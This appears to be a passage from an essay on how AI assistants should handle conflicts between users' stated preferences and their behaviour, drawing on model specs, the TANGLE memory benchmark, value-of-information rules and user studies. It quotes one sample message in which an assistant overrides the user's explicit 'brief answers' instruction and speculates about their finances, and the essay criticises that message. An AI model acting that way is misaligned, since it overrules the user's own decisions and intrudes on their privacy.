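| Inferred goals | Consider the deeper aim behind a request, and ask if the request is truly ambiguous | Never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank |
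| Wellbeing | Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, without paternalism | Raise consequences the user may have overlooked, and leave the decision to them |
| Engagement | Be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is | Do not optimise for immediate approval |

Askell and Carlsmith divide helpfulness into several parts, including a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, and right to decide matters within their own life. In their programming examples, Claude should mention other bugs it notices while fixing one, but need not fix them. If it disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, it can say so and should then try to do it the user's way. It should also avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

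On wellbeing, Askell and Carlsmith move closer to the idea of a role. They say Claude should accept the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection, which is a test of endorsed preferences. But to avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude should draw on what people have generally learned about being a good presence in someone's life. They give flattery and encouraging isolation as examples of harm, and moralising as an example of disrespect. These standards do not come from any one user's preferences.

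OpenAI addresses the dilemma more directly. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, it rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Instead, GPT should consider how the user might respond to new information or to a chance to think more carefully. For example, if a user may regret sending an angry email, GPT can raise that possibility but must not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". GPT can therefore use its estimate of the user's endorsed preference as a reason to speak up but not to overrule the user, which answers much of the worry about paternalism.

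The Spec also has rules about memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that GPT should distinguish what a user said from what it concluded, and should treat a one-off request as a lasting preference only if the user says so. When a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly, GPT should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the payee's bank details have changed.

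By these rules, GPT should keep giving brief answers to the user who saved "Keep answers brief" until they say otherwise, because it can only infer from their follow-up questions that they want longer ones. Each follow-up is itself an instruction, though, so GPT should answer it as fully as the user asks. Claude has more room for judgement and could do the same, or decide that the user's final goal calls for a slightly fuller first answer. The practical difference may be small. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character, and many of OpenAI's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The bank-details example seems to be one of these, since hardly anybody would want the agent to pay without asking.

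Both companies admit that their models may not fully follow these documents. In the lottery experiment, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow a written prompt over past choices, but the experiment does not test the current rules because both models are older than the revised Spec.

### A student who asks to be taught

In September a student tells an assistant, "Teach me the method, don't just give me the answers." By November, most of the student's messages ask for the answer to a particular problem. If the assistant's hints have been confusing, there may be no real conflict, and the assistant should teach better. The harder case is when the hints are good and the student skips them.

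An assistant that followed the student's behaviour would give answers without explanations, abandoning the student's only stated aim. Strictly following the September statement would mean refusing every direct request, and the student could get the same answer from another assistant within seconds. The student would probably endorse being taught, though one with two other assignments due that night might endorse taking one answer and going to bed.

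Askell and Carlsmith discuss a similar case. They note that someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but they make an exception for people who have said they want to become more skilled, as the student has. OpenAI's aims are similar. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the Spec's five values is to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that GPT should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. A student who asks whether copying answers is good preparation should therefore get an honest reply.

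A reasonable policy would be to begin with a hint or the first step, and to give the answer if the student asks again. This treats the September statement as the default and the repeated request as an exception the student has the right to make. The student is delayed by a few seconds, but the assistant doesn't force them to keep their own resolution.

The stakes depend more on the pattern of requests than on any single one. A student who takes one answer loses little practice and can make it up with a similar exercise. If the student takes 40 answers in a row, the loss may appear only in the exam, when it is too late to fix. The assistant therefore has more reason to mention the September aim after the tenth request than after the first.

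Evidence of reflection can change the policy in either direction. If the student wrote in September, "Make me try first, even when I beg," they foresaw the late-night requests, and the assistant should resist them for longer. If they write in November that they have changed courses and only need to pass, the September statement is out of date. If a school provides the assistant as a tutor and forbids answers to graded work, the student cannot waive that rule, because it also protects the teacher and the other students.

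### Ordering against a diet

A user might tell an assistant about a dietary restriction and then ask it to order food that violates the restriction. OpenAI's rule about inferred preferences does not resolve this conflict, because the order is an explicit instruction. The user has given two instructions of equal rank, and the assistant can place the order, ask the user first or refuse.

A simple calculation helps with the choice between ordering and asking. Let *p* be the probability that the order is a mistake by the user's own standards, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user with a question. If a question would catch the mistake, the assistant should ask when:

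*p × L > c*

The table sets *c* to 1 and uses invented numbers for the rest.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | *p × L* | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vegetarian orders a chicken curry by name | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | Order |
| A vegetarian orders a vegetable curry that contains fish sauce | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Ask |
| The same curry goes into a basket that the user will check before paying | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Add it |
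| A user with a peanut allergy orders satay by name | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | Ask |
| A user who once mentioned losing weight orders cake | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | Order |
| A user who wrote "no desserts this month, even if I ask" orders cake | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | Ask |

The user with the allergy has probably ordered the satay for somebody else, but a 2% chance of a mistake is enough to justify a question because the harm could be severe and irreversible. The vegetarian who names chicken knows what chicken is, so a question would probably only annoy them. Reversibility matters because it affects *L*. Checking the basket makes a mistake easy to correct, but only if the user would notice the fish sauce, and an assistant should not rely on that when the user has an allergy.

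The last two rows differ in how much thought the user had given to the conflict. A passing remark about weight is weak evidence of whether the user wants cake tonight. The user who wrote "even if I ask" had thought about this situation, so they are more likely to regret the order. This is also the strongest case for refusing, since the user asked the assistant to do so in advance. But circumstances change, and the assistant may not know that it is the user's birthday. Asking first gives the user a chance to remember the resolution and still lets them drop it.

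The calculation still needs a standard, because someone has to supply *L*. A developer with no religious beliefs might consider accidentally eating pork no worse than getting the wrong pizza topping, while a devout Muslim or Jewish user might consider it one of the worst mistakes an assistant could make. Behaviour can't reveal the size of that loss if the user has always avoided it. The assistant should therefore take the user's word for how serious the restriction is, even if it relies on behaviour to judge how spicy they like their food.

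Suggestions need different treatment from orders. Suppose the vegetarian has knowingly ordered chicken every Friday for two months, and now asks for a restaurant without mentioning meat. A vegetarian suggestion is only a minor inconvenience if they have quietly given up the diet, since they can ask for something else. But if they are still trying to keep to it, suggesting fried chicken makes the next lapse easier, and the idea would have come from the assistant.

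## How can an assistant tell a user that their words and behaviour differ?

Before an assistant can ask a user about a divergence, it has to notice one and decide whether it is worth raising. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, tested both abilities with TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 cases in which an assistant's memories of a user conflict and do not show which of them applies.

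### Noticing a conflict and handling it

Each case involves one of 40 fictional people. The model receives 8 to 11 memories about the matter, six more on related subjects, and an ordinary request for help that leaves out the fact needed to resolve the conflict. Two other models act as judges and score the reply from 0 to 4 on each of five abilities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for what is missing, and staying faithful to the memories. The last column gives each judge's average total, out of 20.

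| Kind of conflict | Cases | Example | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference depends on context | 193 | Greg, a firefighter, drinks only when he is off duty the next day. He asks how to handle drinking but doesn't mention tomorrow | 14.8 and 15.0 |
| Behaviour swings back and forth | 121 | Ethan has started a detailed budget three times and dropped it each time. He asks for the best way to set one up | 10.8 and 10.1 |
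| Sources disagree | 227 | Two bank employees have told Amina that she has a business account, but a printed summary calls it personal | 11.9 and 11.6 |

The third group can include cases where a person's own report contradicts what a system inferred from their behaviour, but most of its topics are records, such as custody agreements and insurance claims. The second group, which comes closest to a divergence between words and behaviour, was the hardest. On it, the models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for staying faithful to the memories, but 0.65 to 1.03 for matching confidence to the evidence and less than 0.7 for asking questions. A reply with no question scores 0 for asking, and one with an irrelevant question scores 1. In a typical failure, a model would describe Ethan's three lapsed budgets accurately and then recommend a fourth budget.

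The five models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of today's strongest, which may score higher. The scoring also doesn't account for the burden of interrupting the user. A model loses marks when it skips a question because the answer isn't worth the user's time, even though the user might prefer not to be asked.

Extra information about a user can make a reply look more thoughtful than it is. In one case, a user named Riley keeps restarting and abandoning the same piano practice routine. When GPT-4o also received unrelated memories, such as Riley's liking for pop arrangements, it gave more personal advice but still did not ask why the routine kept failing. One judge raised the score from 8 to 11, and the other lowered it from 9 to 7.

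Those tests gave the models complete memories. Yang and colleagues also turned the memories into about 64 conversations per person and had four memory systems extract what mattered. Letta preserved the full conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. One user had tried a shared exercise app and a log on the fridge before deciding to walk alone without tracking anything. Some systems kept only that final decision. That memory is true, but it gives the assistant no sign that the preference might change again.

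### Six possible responses

Fixed rules did poorly because they ignore the pattern that makes the conflict informative. An assistant that follows Ethan's most recent behaviour will tell him to restart the detailed budget, which lasted three weeks the first time, two weeks the second and ten days the third. Counting the memories on each side does not work much better. In the context cases, the count was tied 28% of the time, and either tied or decided by a single memory 71.5% of the time. Always asking delays help that the user may need now, and always listing the alternatives leaves the user to choose between them. Searching the memories for opposing words detected only 18% of conflicts.

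Yang and colleagues propose a policy called CAAP, in which the model notes what is uncertain, chooses one of six actions, and then writes a reply that carries it out. Under CAAP, the model should choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. The table applies the six actions to the user who saved "Keep answers brief" and then asked for more after four of five short tax answers.

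| Action | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|
| Commit | Keep tax answers short |
| Answer conditionally | Give the short answer, then add one sentence on when the exceptions matter |
| Ask | Find out whether the short answers left something out |
| Verify | Check the old answers against the tax authority's guidance for missing points |
| Defer | Change nothing until the user has asked a few more tax questions |
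| Try something reversible | Include the reasons in the next three tax answers, then go back to short ones |

Claude Sonnet 5 varied its response sensibly with the kind of conflict, although the models received no label for it. It chose a reversible trial in 68% of the cases of swinging behaviour, a conditional answer in 52% of the context cases and verification in 74% of the cases where sources disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed to one answer in 37% of the swinging cases and 40% of those where sources disagreed.

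All three models tested with CAAP matched their advice to the evidence better when using it, though Gemini's replies covered less of the relevant information and its overall score barely changed. Some improvement was likely from the start, because CAAP prompts models to be cautious in ways that raise their scores. The comparison relied on a single model as judge, and no real users reported whether the new replies helped them more.

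### When is a question worth the interruption?

The rule for the food orders also applies here: ask when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds *c*, the cost of interrupting. If *p* now stands for the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, and *L* is still the loss if it is wrong, the assistant should ask when:

*(1 − p) × L > c*

In the first calculation for the brief-answers user, the most likely explanation was that they wanted brevity only on familiar topics, with a probability of 0.88. The table uses that probability and sets *c* to 0.2, on a scale where one reply of the wrong length counts as a loss of 1.

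| What a wrong guess would affect | *L* | *(1 − p) × L* | Action | Confidence needed to skip the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The length of one reply | 1 | 0.12 | Don't ask | 80% |
| The length of the next ten replies | 10 | 1.2 | Ask | 98% |
| A non-refundable purchase | 20 | 2.4 | Ask | 99% |

The last column is *1 − c/L*. The assistant is 88% confident in every row, which is enough for one reply but far too little for the purchase. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) criticises systems that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, because the right threshold depends on the stakes. It proposes that a language model estimate how much the possible answers to a question would improve its final decision, and ask only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests on tasks such as medical diagnosis and choosing a flight, this method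 did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The middle row suggests that a lasting divergence soon becomes worth asking about, even if no single reply is. But that result depends on the user putting up with ten bad replies in silence. If the user would object after the first one, adding a loss of 0.2, then *L* is only 1.2 and the expected loss is about 0.14. In that case, the assistant should act on its best guess without asking.

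*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and perhaps hearing a correction. When simulated users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit. In simulated household tasks without such corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a system that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, asked fewer questions as they reasoned more.

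Real users may be less reliable critics than simulated ones. If an assistant starts giving longer tax answers without explanation, a user may skim them and never say that the shorter ones were better. An assistant that tries a reversible change should therefore tell the user what it changed and how to undo it.

How disruptive an interruption is also depends on its timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites an experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey in which people's results on a task depended on when they were interrupted. The best time to interrupt the tax user is probably just after an answer, when they have what they came for. A question about their reading habits would be much more annoying before they learn whether they can claim an expense.

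### If the answer doesn't settle the matter

The rule assumes that the user's answer is correct, but the answer is another stated preference and may be wrong like any other. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on how AI agents can detect changed preferences, includes this possibility in a similar calculation. If the answer is wrong with probability *ε*, the expected cost of asking and following the answer is *c + εL*, so the assistant should ask only when:

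*(1 − p − ε) × L > c*

For the non-refundable purchase, a 10% chance of a wrong answer reduces the left-hand side from 2.4 to 0.4, which still justifies a question. If the chance is 12% or more, asking is pointless however high the stakes, because the answer is no more reliable than the guess. The paper does not estimate how often real answers are wrong. *ε* is probably close to zero for a question about a peanut allergy, but it may be much higher for "Do you generally prefer detailed explanations?", since people's general statements about themselves predicted their choices poorly in several studies.

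It should help to ask a more specific question. The assistant could show a short and a fuller answer to the same tax question and ask which the user would rather have received. This avoids words like "detailed", which people understand differently, but the assistant must still interpret the user's choice. If the problem is self-control, the user may pick the short answer at lunchtime and the long one at eleven at night. By asking again, the assistant would learn more about what the user prefers in each mood, but not which preference it should follow.

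### How do people react?

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 people inferences drawn from their own ChatGPT histories, and each person rated about 12 of them. Participants rated most of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. When they rated how they felt about seeing the inferences, "interested" averaged 4.3 and "upset" averaged 1.7. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

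Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. Average comfort was 1.7 for these 23 inferences, 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected, and 4.8 for the 82 that were lowest on both measures. When one participant saw the inference that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the claim, but she hadn't expected the system to be able to work it out. An assistant may be able to reduce this surprise by showing which messages led to a conclusion.

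Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered inaccurate, but also with 15 they considered accurate. The 15 included a claim about legal records and gender identity, and details of unpublished research. An assistant may therefore do better not to raise a sensitive matter, even when it is confident about it.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Some participants feared that advertisers would exploit their weaknesses. A gap between what people say and do can reveal such a weakness. For example, a shop would gain from knowing that a customer keeps trying and failing to give up sweets.

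Participants wanted more control than a single off switch would give. The table lists the main controls they asked for or that Monteiro and colleagues recommend in response, with examples for the brief-answers user.

| Control | Example |
|---|---|
| See the evidence | Open the four messages in which the user asked for more |
| Accept or reject | Reject "wants detailed tax answers" before the assistant uses it |
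| Correct | Change it to "wants exceptions mentioned" |
| Restrict | Use it for tax and nowhere else |
| Set an expiry date | Forget it after the tax deadline |
| Approve sharing | Decide whether an accounting app may see it |

The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and had agreed to look at inferences about themselves. Someone who only wanted help with a tax return might be less curious and more startled. The study also did not separately examine inferences that contradicted what a person had said, and people may find these less welcome.

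Psychologists have studied contradictions between people's words and behaviour, mainly as a way to change behaviour. In a technique called induced hypocrisy, people endorse a norm and then recall times when they broke it. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, 2019) combined 38 studies and found that the technique strengthened people's intentions to follow the norm and made them more likely to follow it. A reminder from an assistant could have the same effect. If a user hears that they keep breaking their own "brief answers" rule, they may stop asking follow-up questions, and the assistant may conclude that they wanted brevity all along.

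Results vary, though. In *Consistent or inconsistent?*, Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni (2022) had 222 people read about carbon emissions and individual responsibility for them. One group then recalled how often they had failed to act in environmentally friendly ways, another recalled how often they had succeeded, and a control group recalled nothing. People who recalled failures felt worse than the control group and agreed more strongly that change was unnecessary (2.62 against 1.94), but their intentions were no different. Those who recalled successes were more likely than the control group to feel they had already done enough.

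Suppose an assistant tells a user that they have broken their diet nine times, and the user answers that the diet was never important. The user may have changed their mind, or they may be defending themselves against an unpleasant remark. A question that sounds like an accusation can therefore annoy the user and make their answer less reliable.

In both lines of research on hypocrisy, participants relied on memory, whereas an assistant could show users a log of their behaviour. Kim and colleagues came a little closer to this when they asked young adults why they had engaged with news they did not want in an ideal feed. Participants tended to blame the ranking algorithm, the pull of controversy and the platform's need for revenue. These explanations are plausible, but they spare the person any blame. One participant said the interview had made them realise that what appeared on their "For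 You" page "isn't always something I care about or agree with". The interview may have prompted some useful reflection, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much, or whether the participant used the app differently afterwards.

### A bad message and a good one

Suppose the assistant has decided to raise the matter with the brief-answers user. Here is a bad way to do it:

> You say you want brief answers, but your behaviour shows that you really prefer detailed ones. You seem worried about money and need more reassurance than you admit. I've updated your preferences to give you detailed answers.

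The user never claimed to behave consistently, so "you say" followed by "you really" sounds like an accusation. The message gives no evidence that the user could check. It treats one explanation as certain and adds a guess about money worries that the user didn't ask for and may find humiliating. By the time the user reads it, the assistant has already overridden their only explicit instruction. A better message would be:

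> You asked me to keep answers brief, and I did for your last five tax questions, but you asked for more after four of them. I may have left out something you needed, or you may want more detail on tax than on other subjects. Shall I include the reasons in your next three tax answers? If not, I'll keep them short and won't ask again.

The first two sentences contain only what the user said and did, taken from the assistant's stored record, so a user who remembers things differently can dispute a fact before any argument about motives begins. The next sentence gives two possible explanations, starting with the one in which the assistant is at fault, so that the message is less likely to sound like criticism.

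The message leaves out the possibility that the user reads more than they would like to. The follow-up questions are the only evidence for it, and suggesting it could easily offend. If the user had written that they saved the setting to get to bed earlier, the assistant could mention that reason in the user's own words. Even without that mention, someone struggling with self-control can turn down the offer without explaining why.

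The proposed change is small and temporary. After three longer answers, the assistant returns to the saved setting unless the user asks it to continue, so a user who forgets about the trial is not committed to it. The user can refuse without losing anything. The assistant should record the refusal and keep its promise not to ask again, because a second request the following week would teach the user that refusing has no effect.

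The message is about 70 words, which is long for someone who asked for brevity. The assistant could shorten it to "Want the reasons included in tax answers?", but that gives no evidence and suggests only one explanation. The shorter version may be good enough for a matter this minor, though the extra words are easier to justify for a change to someone's diet or finances.

### What can still go wrong

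Even a polite message can expose something private, such as a user's drinking, if it appears while a partner is using the account or a colleague is looking at the screen. Monteiro and colleagues found that some inferences came from another person's use of a shared account. The assistant should describe the evidence as narrowly as it can, for example as "tax questions" instead of "questions about your debts". It should usually wait for the user to bring up a sensitive subject, or note the difference on the page where the user reviews what the assistant remembers. Imminent danger, such as an allergen in an order, is a reason to speak up sooner.

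The assistant can also steer the user towards its own explanation. Nisbett and Wilson found that people often explain their behaviour by whatever cause seems plausible, and the assistant's message suggests two. A user who had no particular reason for asking follow-up questions may sincerely report one of these causes. Offering several explanations makes this less likely, but the user may never think of one that isn't listed. An open question such as "Was anything missing?" leads the user less but takes more effort to answer.

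The proposal itself may also sway users, just as automatic enrolment in a savings plan greatly increased membership. A tired user may agree to longer answers about tax because agreeing is the easiest way to end the conversation. Developers could check for this by randomly varying which option the assistant proposes. If 80% of users accept an offer of longer answers, and 80% of similar users accept an offer to keep them short, their agreement is very weak evidence of the length they want. This check matters most when the developer earns more from one of the options.

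Asking too often makes each question less useful. The tenth question in a week is more irritating than the first, which raises *c*. Users who are tired of questions may also click "yes" without reading, which raises *ε*. Monteiro and colleagues see a similar tension in what their participants wanted. Reviewing every inference gives people the most control but could become unmanageable. Broad settings take less effort because they ignore the context of each request. They leave open how to balance control and effort.

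An assistant could reduce the burden on the user by raising at most one divergence per conversation, choosing the one where an answer would help most. It would ask about a possible allergy before a preference about tone, and about a pattern that affects every reply before one that appears twice a year. Many minor divergences would then never be raised, so the user would occasionally get a slightly unsuitable reply, such as a tax answer that was a little too short.
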